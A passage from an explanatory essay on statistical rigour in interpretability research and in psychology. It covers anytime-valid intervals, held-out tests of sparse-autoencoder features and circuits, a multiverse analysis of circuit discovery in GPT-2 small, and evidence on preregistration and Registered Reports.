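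In the simpler of two versions, the researcher has a total error allowance δ, such as 5%, and spends a little of it at each prompt. The amount spent at the nth prompt is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these amounts add up to δ even if the researcher never stops. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts extends on each side of the average by

bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n )

After 2,000 prompts this is about 0.070. The corresponding formula for a single look gives about 0.030, so allowing repeated looks makes the interval a little more than twice as wide.

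The second version is much more efficient. It works like a gambler betting against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The researcher therefore rules out every value against which the gambler does so. The values that remain form the interval, which shrinks quickly when the scores vary little because the gambler soon beats the wrong values.

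Asiaee tried both on circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. The test copied the activations of a circuit's heads from the original sentence into the altered one, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the model's preference for the right name this restored. For a circuit of 13 heads, the average was 0.972. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875. So confirmation can require little data. But a circuit with only 3 heads averaged 0.964 and passed after 110 prompts, so passing doesn't show which circuit describes the model best.

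The guarantee covers one quantity that the researcher names in advance, measured on independent draws from a stated population. A researcher who tests K circuits and reports the best one has to correct for all K, for example with the Bonferroni correction. The population includes the interventions as well as the prompts, and changing the interventions can change the result a lot. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped some internal values between images to test whether the simplified network still agreed with the original. One simplified network agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both numbers can have valid intervals, so readers need to know whether the researcher chose 10% before seeing the results.

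Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* extends testing with repeated looks at the data to a whole dictionary of features. The method accumulates evidence for each feature from paired ablations and controls the false discovery rate across all features, however they are correlated. Because it uses ablations, it tests whether the model depends on a feature, whereas Enkhbayar's procedure tests only whether the feature is associated with a label.

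### A failed prediction and its replacement

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied when an autoencoder represents a family of concepts, such as fruit, with one shared feature instead of separate features for apples, bananas and pears. After their first prediction failed, they found a claim by search and then tested it on fresh data.

Their theory compares costs. Suppose k members of the family are active at once, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how far each member differs from what they all share. Separate features reproduce the activations exactly and cost λk. A single shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore at least as cheap when

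λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The theory predicted that families with a higher threshold would be less likely to merge. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test of this on 50 families of nouns, using a public dictionary for Pythia-160m. They measured merging by the share of a family's words that had the same most active feature, and used the family's size as k in the formula. The prediction would pass if the correlation between the threshold and merging was −0.6 or lower, and would count as falsified if it was above −0.3. The correlation was +0.41.

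They traced much of this to the measure. In a family of K words, a given feature has a 1/K chance of coming first by luck, so small families look more merged than large ones. The formula also gives small families a higher threshold, which raises the correlation whether or not the theory is right. Before measuring anything on the larger Pythia-410m, they committed to publishing a replication on that model. It also failed, with a correlation of +0.49.

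Zhang and colleagues then used the 50 families to develop a different statistic, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the individual members. The new correlations were −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. These results were exploratory, because the researchers had chosen how to calculate the shared direction at each layer by looking at the same families. They then fixed the procedure and applied it to new families, 75 at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. The correlations were −0.605 and −0.914, both slightly weaker than before, as one would expect if the statistic had been chosen partly because it happened to fit the first families. When they replaced each family's members with words from other families, none of 500 random versions produced correlations as strong.

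The project took less than two hours on a GPU. It is a good example of an exploratory claim gaining a stronger status, but the second test confirmed only that the new statistic works for other noun families in the same dictionary. It did not support the original prediction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not fully apply to trained dictionaries. Their abstract mentions the successful held-out test, but the failed preregistered test appears only in the body of the paper. Labelling the held-out test "planned" would be accurate, but readers would also want to know that it was the second attempt.

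### Fresh prompts and the effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues point out that no amount of held-out text can show whether an activation that predicts a model's output also affects it. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first will predict the output perfectly on the discovery prompts and any new ones, but changing it will not affect the output.

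They prove a general version of this. An intervention can push activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary prompts, and scores based on those prompts then can't determine its effect. The researcher has to intervene or use the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each activation.

The gap was large in the four models they studied, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered with features that a standard discovery method had selected, the typical effect was only 3% to 5% of what the features' association with the output implied. They also ablated single features. Among the ablations that had any effect, predictions from the association got the direction of the effect right 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from gradients. They counted a prediction of no effect as wrong.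 A researcher who confirms on new prompts that a feature is associated with a behaviour therefore hasn't confirmed that the feature controls it.

An appendix lists which analyses were prespecified and which were post hoc. Three of the prespecified criteria were about ablating whole sets of features. The first two held in all four models: gradients predicted the effects better than associations did, and small ablations behaved as the mathematics implied. The third criterion was that interactions among the features should account for more than half of the error that remained when the researchers ablated a full set. It had to hold in at least three models but held only in Gemma-2-9B.

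The list also shows that one result in the abstract came from a post hoc analysis. Features chosen with gradients had larger effects on held-out prompts than features chosen by correlation, but Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their overall results. Holding out prompts guarded against luck in the choice of features but not in the choice of comparison, and readers can see this only because the appendix reports both choices.

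### Three stages in a neutrino model

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) planned to use separate data for each stage of their study. Their model reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into five parts: 75% for training the autoencoder, 10% for checking its quality, 7% for finding features, 6% for retesting them and 2% for interventions.

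In the first stage, association, they ranked 1,024 features by how well each separated clean events from those dominated by weaker, noisier signals. A main candidate needed a score of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the second stage, selectivity, they compared events alike in brightness, direction and number of light pulses, so that a feature couldn't pass just by tracking one of these. They then retested on new events without changing the thresholds.

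Feature 640 scored 0.913 in the search and 0.911 on the new events, where it still scored 0.787 in the strictest matched comparison. Luck had contributed almost nothing to the search score, because there were tens of thousands of events and only 1,024 features. Feature 946 scored only 0.601 across all the events, and 0.510 after matching, so the researchers rejected it. Someone who read only the top examples would have found it as convincing as feature 640, because clean events were about 15 times as common as usual among the events that most activated each feature. The researchers list the rejected candidates alongside the successful ones.

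The third stage tested causal relevance. A feature counted as causal only if removing it had a large enough effect, and a clearly larger one than removing 20 other features that were active about as often. Removing feature 640 increased the error in predicting direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the other features. For scale, replacing all the activations at that point with their average moved the prediction by 56 degrees. So the model represents how clean an event is, but the part that predicts direction barely uses it.

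Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error in direction. Removing feature 640 raised this predicted error by roughly a third. The feature was therefore causal for the second output although it was irrelevant to the first, so a claim that a feature is causal is incomplete unless it names the output. They thought of the second output after seeing the first result, and tested both outputs on the same 2% of events. The effect was about 15 times their minimum, so reusing the events probably made little difference here, but it could matter for a smaller effect.

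### What counts as fresh

New prompts are enough to test a claim about one fixed model. If the claim is that feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small responds to the word "keys", only the text can vary, because the model's weights will not change. How different the new text should be depends on the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and notes that a feature for a grammatical distinction should still respond when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not. It also recommends testing on texts that are easily mistaken for positive examples.

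*Falsification, Not Exposure* reused the same programming tasks for its second test, with only new random seeds and newly generated model text. This could reveal that a result came from lucky sampling, but not that it held only for those tasks.

Retraining the autoencoder can show whether a feature reflects something in the model or appears in only one dictionary. The features come out in a different order each time, so the researcher has to match them by direction or by what activates them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four dictionaries and found a counterpart of feature 640, their feature for clean events, under a different number in each. The counterpart passed every selectivity check in three dictionaries, and removing it raised the predicted error in all four. Their main feature for noisy events passed every check only in the original dictionary, so the claim about clean events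 has stronger support.

A feature with no counterpart in a second dictionary is harder to interpret. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features, so a second dictionary may work as well as the first and still divide up the activations differently. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, they found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. According to their theory, a dictionary learns the most common features of its training text first, so a second dictionary could miss a real feature that was rare in its own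 training text. A missing match is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than a match is for it.

To find out whether a mechanism is a regular product of training or an accident of one run, researchers have to train the model again. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that models keep or lose during training, reserves three random seeds for this. The researchers chose the seeds before training any models with them. They attest that they have never evaluated, inspected or plotted the resulting models, which they are saving for registered predictions. Retraining is practical for small models but would be extremely expensive for the largest ones. The claim also has to be general enough to apply to a retrained model. "Some heads copy the remaining name" could be true of a retrained GPT-2 small, but there is no reason to expect those heads to be in the same positions.

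Researchers can also test whether a finding holds in other models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, preregistered its tests separately for five language models. For each model, the researchers used discovery data to find the relevant layers, then froze those layers along with the held-out examples, six predictions and a pass mark for each confirmatory prediction. This let them test the predictions across models even though the layers differed. They used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones, so the five tests weren't completely independent. If a prediction fails in a second model, the finding may still be true of the first, but researchers shouldn't claim it holds for language models in general.

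### Looking at the model before filing a plan

A time stamp can't rule out that a researcher downloaded an open model, ran the planned test privately, and registered the plan only after the test passed. The time stamp itself may need corroboration, because Git, the version-control system these studies use, takes a commit's date from the author's computer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports also uploading each plan before the held-out run, which can leave a record on someone else's server.

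A researcher can look at a model before registering a hypothesis and still test the hypothesis on fresh data. If they form it from 10,000 prompts and test it on newly drawn ones, the 10,000 serve as discovery data. The problem arises when a researcher rehearses the test and chooses among the results, for example by privately trying 20 batches of prompts and registering a successful one as held-out data.

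When a program generates the prompts, the researcher can easily prevent this by including the program in the plan and specifying a random seed nobody knows yet, such as the result of a lottery draw the following week. The researcher then can't have tried those prompts in advance. However, this protects only against chance results. Someone who has already seen feature 17,491 respond to "keys" can register that as a prediction and will almost certainly be right. The result will be accurate, but it won't show that the researcher understood the model well enough to foresee it.

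*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of features in Gemma, a model that was already public. The researchers froze the hypotheses, decision rule and analysis before inspecting the measurements. They also verified that the data they analysed matched the frozen file byte for byte. That check proves which data they used, but not that they hadn't looked at the data earlier.

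The result was the opposite of what they had predicted, which is better evidence that they hadn't seen it before registering the prediction. Researchers who had seen it would have had little reason to register a prediction they knew would fail. The same reasoning applies to the first test in *HiPACE*. But readers can't make this inference when a registered prediction succeeds, which is when they would most like to know whether the researchers had looked.

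## How much the choice of analysis changes the circuit reported

A researcher can register an analysis before seeing any results and still report a circuit that someone with equally reasonable settings would not have found. Labelling a claim as planned mainly protects readers from results chosen because they looked good by chance. If the settings matter more than chance, the label will protect readers less than they might expect. Vaccaro's simulation showed how much settings can change the results of behavioural experiments, and researchers have since looked for the same problem in circuits.

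### One task analysed 15,840 ways

In August 2026 Mahale published a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuit discovery. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every combination of a set of defensible choices and reports how much the results vary. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to file a description of how the system works, and Mahale's practical concern was whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

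Mahale searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that performs indirect object identification (IOI), varying seven choices and taking every option from a published implementation. Seven scoring methods, 22 combinations of ablation and altered prompts, two wordings and five random seeds (each giving a different sample of prompts) made 1,540 searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds for the circuit's size to each search gave 18,480 specifications, or complete sets of choices. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840.

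Only 7,561 of these produced a claim, because the threshold rule accepted no circuit for the rest. Just 13 of the 3,960 specifications using comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, produced no claim, compared with 3,083 of those using sufficiency, which is based on how well the circuit does alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%.

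A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). Nine different claims were possible.

### The flip rate

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and Σ sums over all the claims. Suppose that, of ten specifications, five point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, of which 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. Two researchers who picked different specifications at random would therefore disagree more than two thirds of the time, even though half of the specifications support the same claim.

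Mahale's 7,561 specifications had a flip rate of 73.2%. The plan had set 20% as the threshold for calling the claims unstable, and the highest possible rate with nine claims is about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other, and neither comes close to the 80% support that Mahale's most lenient standard required for filing a claim. Moving the boundaries between the size classes gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the result doesn't depend much on where Mahale drew them.

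In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both, partly because the circuits differed in size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10,000 contained all the connections in a circuit of 10, the overlap would be only 0.1%.

Comparing circuits of different sizes also inflates the flip rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and reduced the claim to the layers alone, the rate fell to 27.1%. That is still above the 20% threshold, but it averages two very different groups. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, probably because circuits that large include something from nearly every part of the model. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

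### A rejected hypothesis

Mahale also tested the hypothesis that claims from discovered circuits would be as stable as claims from random circuits of matching sizes. The results contradicted it. At first the random circuits looked more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. This was another effect of size, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and MLPs and so always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random ones.

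Random circuits were still more stable at sizes between 500 and 2,000 connections, but only because they were spread evenly through the model. A method that always gave the same wrong answer would have a flip rate of zero, so a low rate is not evidence that a claim is true.

Mahale reported the hypothesis as rejected and warned readers not to rely on the direction of the pooled result. Mahale had also predicted that the claims would disagree more than the circuits' answers did. They did overall, by 33 percentage points against a required 10, but the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported the planned result as supported, with a similar warning, and put the breakdown by size beside it.

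Mahale kept an unusually detailed record of how these results were produced. Mahale time-stamped the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also logged every deviation from the plan, with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. The log allowed additions but no edits. Mahale did not fix the scoring method that crashed, because the study was partly a test of the software. A reader learns much more from this log than from the word "planned", because the log gives the timing of each decision separately.

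### Whether chance or choice matters more

To find out which choices mattered most, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs that shared a particular setting. Pairs with the same metric disagreed 59.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for all pairs. Sharing the kind of ablation reduced the rate to 70.1%, and sharing the random seed reduced it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The choice of metric therefore seems to matter far more than which prompts the random seed selects.

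The comparison may somewhat understate the effect of chance, though, because two specifications with the same seed still differ in other ways that could make them disagree. The flip rate between runs that differ only in their seed would measure chance better.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of chance more directly and found it was larger. They resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their connections on average. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, they tried seven configurations on the same data and compared each circuit with a typical one. On two of the three tasks, the lowest overlaps were 7% and 9%. On the third,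 subject-verb agreement, no overlap was below 53%.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the 56% is an average over several models and the others are worst cases from a single model. Oddly, circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 79%, more than circuits from resampled versions of a single dataset. Chance may therefore matter less than the 56% suggests for a researcher who can easily generate new prompts.

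Part of the chance variation comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. A common method, EAP-IG, changes the input from the altered prompt to the original in small steps, then multiplies the average gradient over those steps by the total change in the activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, which is more accurate when the activation changes unevenly. With four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, this method's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

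Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found variation that neither luck nor the analyst's settings would explain. When they tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings. If so, a claim to have found "the circuit" for the task would be too broad even if the analysis were perfect. Rewording had little effect in Mahale's study, but Mahale tried only two wordings.

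Some choices are so small that few researchers would think to plan or report them. Chen and colleagues ran the pruning algorithm ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, and got substantially different circuits. Each removal affects the next measurement, so when two connections serve the same function, the order may determine which one ACDC keeps.

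For circuits, the analyst's choices seem to be at least as large a problem as chance, and probably a larger one. This doesn't necessarily hold for feature labels, because searching 16,384 candidates creates many more opportunities for chance findings.

### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a simple copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. They made a separate set of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth set that mixed frequencies. They then used ACDC to extract three circuits per set from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

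The circuits seemed to specialise in rarer or more common words when compared by their connections. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% to 76%, depending on the model, and circuits from the same band overlapped by one to three percentage points more. Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared with only one band to those that appeared with every set. The additions improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, copying activations from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another also made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

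Repeated searches within one band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits performed about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own.

To check whether these tests would have missed a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of the networks, ablation confirmed that separate groups of components handled the two rules. In these six, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in small networks built to contain them.

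Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse analysis were not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on 60% of examples, but their kappa was only 0.015, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

That reply is weak, because Makou and colleagues also found kappas near zero between circuits from the same band, where there is the least reason to suspect different mechanisms. Kappa can be low simply because the circuits make their errors independently. Two circuits that each get 90% of examples right would then agree on 82% of examples and have a kappa of zero, whether or not they work in the same way.

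Another problem is that Mahale's smallest circuits got only about 51% of examples right, which is no better than guessing if the task was to choose between two names. A researcher using defensible settings would still notice that such a circuit didn't work and would probably not publish it. A flip rate for only the circuits that perform the task well would be more informative, and it could be much lower or nearly as high.

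Some defensible methods are better than others. When Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the copying task and kept as many connections as ACDC had, the circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99%. If two methods give different circuits and one method's circuits barely work, readers should believe the other method rather than treat the question as open.

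However, Makou and colleagues' result doesn't justify the claims in Mahale's study. They varied the prompts and mostly kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale varied both. Even if a circuit in early layers and a circuit in late layers were parts of one computation, a paper that named only the early layers would still mislead readers about where the computation happens.

### Two explanations of one kind of network

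Researchers can also disagree because they look for different things. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and outputs the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that its neurons sort the reorderings into subsets called cosets, such as those that move the second object to fourth place.

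Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier groups of researchers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The account based on matrices left the multiplication step unexplained, and the account based on cosets was compatible with many different weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. In the new explanation, the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, and a neuron that fits this description must have both properties the earlier groups had noticed.

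Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A more complete explanation should give a higher guarantee or a faster calculation. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers identified ways in which many of those differed from the explanation. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, although the researchers caution that this could be partly due to how they translated it into a proof.

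Stander and colleagues supported their explanation with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets in the proposed way, and the results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues could therefore have registered the interventions in advance, got the results they predicted, and still had an incomplete explanation.

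Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs a system for auditing published claims. Both earlier papers had passed peer review, and a reader had no obvious way to choose between them. A multiverse analysis would probably not have helped, because the earlier researchers had noticed different properties of the same neurons rather than used different settings of the same tool.

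### What planning a single analysis leaves open

Suppose a researcher registers one of Mahale's specifications, runs it, and reports that the IOI circuit lies mostly in early layers. The claim is planned, so readers can be confident that the researcher didn't try several specifications and choose one that gave this result. That assurance is useful because anyone who wanted to report "late" could easily have found a specification to support it. But 52% of the specifications that produced a claim placed the circuit in middle or late layers, and readers can't learn this from the label "planned".

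A researcher can reduce the problem by planning several analyses and reporting all of them. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing how the circuit changes with the settings and reporting when a mechanism appears only under some of them. They also tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets overlap by more than 80% on average. A stable circuit could still depend on the settings, so this check would not replace testing them.

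Running every combination often takes too much computing time. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract 75 circuits with ACDC, or roughly ten hours per circuit. At that rate, the 1,320 searches that Mahale completed with faster methods would take about 13,000 hours. Most researchers would have to pick a few alternatives and could pick ones likely to agree, so they should also choose the alternatives before seeing the results.

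A multiverse analysis has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its flip rate depends on which options the researcher includes. Adding methods could lower the rate if they mostly supported the most common claim, so Mahale is wrong to conclude that 73.2% is a lower bound because the software lacked some published methods. The rate also weights every specification equally, while researchers tend to use popular tools with their default settings, so their results may conflict less often than those in Mahale's analysis.

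Mahale studied only one model and one task, and larger models or other behaviours could give a higher or lower rate. GPT-2 small also has backup heads for IOI, which may make circuit searches disagree more on that task than on others. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 searches and criteria for what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper came out.

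## Whether such labels change what authors report

Mahale registered the Pythia-160m replication before running it, so readers should be able to compare the finished paper with the plan. Psychologists have compared hundreds of studies with their plans and found undisclosed changes in many.

Psychologists can separate planned from exploratory work by labelling analyses in the text. They can also preregister a plan so that readers can check the labels against it. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the results, before the researchers carry it out. Of the three, Registered Reports seem to make the most difference to what psychologists publish, though it is less clear why.

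### Unlabelled analyses in papers with a badge

*Psychological Science* published its first article with a "Preregistered" badge in February 2015. To earn the badge, authors declared that their plan was permanently available online, but nobody reviewed the plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 23 articles that had received the badge by November 2017, which had 38 plans between them. The researchers set aside four plans because they couldn't be sure which document was final, and seven because basic details, such as the statistical analysis, were missing.

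Claesen and colleagues compared the other 27 plans with the published studies. Two studies had followed their plans completely, and one had disclosed every change. The remaining 24 had at least one change that the authors hadn't fully disclosed. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Many of the changes counted may have had no effect on the conclusions. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so.

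Claesen and colleagues found that 14 of the 27 studies reported analyses that weren't in the plan, and only three of the 14 disclosed all of them. This is the most direct evidence here on labels in the text, but it somewhat understates how often authors disclosed unplanned analyses, because Claesen and colleagues left out any part of a paper clearly labelled as exploratory. Studies that labelled all their unplanned work that way therefore aren't among the 14.

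*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the published articles. Authors left out a planned hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added one in 57%, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18%. Adding a hypothesis is fine if the authors label it as a later idea, but leaving one out is harder to defend, and a reader who sees only the article can't tell that it happened.

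Only two of these studies demoted a hypothesis from primary to secondary, and this is the evidence most relevant to APA's three groups. Authors may seldom demote hypotheses, or they may seldom rank them in the first place. The study didn't measure how many authors use APA's groups. Neither it nor Claesen and colleagues tested whether readers trust a result less when they see the word "exploratory", or compared papers from before and after a journal began asking for labels. They can therefore show that authors often fail to label unplanned work, but not whether asking for labels helps.

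### Plans too vague to check

A plan is useful for checking labels only if it is specific. *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations* examined the plans for articles published in 2020 by psychologists at institutions in German-speaking countries. It looked for six elements: the predicted results, the measures, the sample size, the exclusion criteria, the analyses and a time stamp. There were 146 plans, according to Bielefeld University, and about half contained all six.

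If a plan has no exclusion criteria, researchers can decide which participants to leave out after seeing the data and still call the study preregistered. The interpretability equivalent would be a plan to ablate a feature, with no replacement specified for its activation. The choice of replacement can determine the result, as it did with Yavuz's neurons.

Plans were no more complete in journals with a higher TOP Factor, a score for how far a journal's policies promote openness. This is weak evidence that strict policies don't help, because Grant and colleagues report that the score has limited reliability and cite evidence that journals with stricter policies publish more transparent research. That evidence is also only an association, and it may reflect careful authors preferring strict journals.

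The problem extends beyond the first badge winners and German-speaking countries. In *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 psychology studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed changes were frequent. They found no sign of improvement over time, but more comprehensive templates usually produced plans that someone else could follow.

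Another team compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written more freely. The plans on the detailed form left researchers less room to choose an analysis later. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.49, which means that in a random pair with one plan of each kind, the detailed one was 49 percentage points more likely to be stricter than to be less strict. But someone had also reviewed the detailed plans for completeness, so the form may not explain the whole difference.

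### Do preregistered studies get different results?

Several of the researchers behind the study of 300 papers also compared the results of 193 preregistered psychology studies with those of similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had earned a preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize for publishing preregistered work. The researchers matched each one with a study from the same year that cited similar literature, and they left out Registered Reports. If preregistration stops researchers from adjusting an analysis until it gives the result they want, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results and smaller effects than their matches.

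The proportion of positive results was about the same in the preregistered studies (69%) as in the others (68%). The average effect was a little smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.36), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The clearest differences were in sample size. The median preregistered study had a sample of 216, compared with 116 for the others, and 55% of the preregistered studies included a calculation of the sample size needed, compared with 23% of the others.

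This is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted results for the planned hypotheses. Ordinary papers often don't state their hypotheses clearly, so for those the researchers counted every result except checks and exploratory tests. Many of these were probably minor results that nobody had much reason to exaggerate. Including them could have lowered the rate for ordinary papers and hidden a real difference. Larger samples could also have helped the preregistered studies detect more true effects, although adjusting for sample size didn't change the outcome.

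The researchers also departed from their plan. They had intended to include predictions of no effect, but later realized that this made the comparison unfair. They excluded those predictions, explained why, and reported the result both ways (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98), so readers can see that the change didn't matter. Most of the badge-winning papers in Claesen and colleagues' sample didn't let readers check whether changes to the plan mattered.

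### Registered Reports

The gap between Registered Reports and ordinary papers is much bigger. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports in psychology published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

It is hard to reach 96% without some kind of selection. Suppose every study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, which is generous for psychology, and a 5% chance of a false positive. If a proportion t of the hypotheses are true, the expected proportion of positive results is

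0.9t + 0.05(1 − t)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the results would be positive. A rate of 44% would require about 46% of the hypotheses to be true, which seems plausible when people test ideas they don't already know to be right. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers counted partial support for a hypothesis as a positive result.

Registered Reports could reduce selection in two ways. Researchers can't easily change the analysis to get a positive result, and the journal can't reject the paper for having a negative one. *An Excess of Positive Results* considers both plausible but doesn't separate their effects. The matched comparison suggests that the journal's commitment may matter more, because plans without that commitment didn't visibly change the proportion of positive results. The two studies counted hypotheses differently, though, so I wouldn't rely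 much on comparing 44% with 69%.

Researchers also choose which studies to submit as Registered Reports. Someone who doubts a famous finding might choose the format because it guarantees publication even if the replication fails. The article *Registered Reports* argues that psychologists otherwise have few incentives to run replications or report negative results, so the format may attract the studies most likely to produce negative results. In the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format worked as intended, and set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

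People often combine the evidence for preregistration with the evidence for Registered Reports. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is working because preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but one of the three studies Vaccaro cites, *An Excess of Positive Results*, is about Registered Reports. Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered studies (64% compared with 79%, and 48% compared with 66%), but they also included Registered Reports. The evidence for plans that no journal has reviewed is more mixed than Vaccaro suggests.

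### The retraction of a paper on rigour

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) seemed to settle the matter in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. They reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate 16 new effects had succeeded, and they credited large samples, preregistration and other rigorous methods. The team included some of psychology's best-known reformers, among them Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, which has done more than almost any other organisation to promote preregistration.

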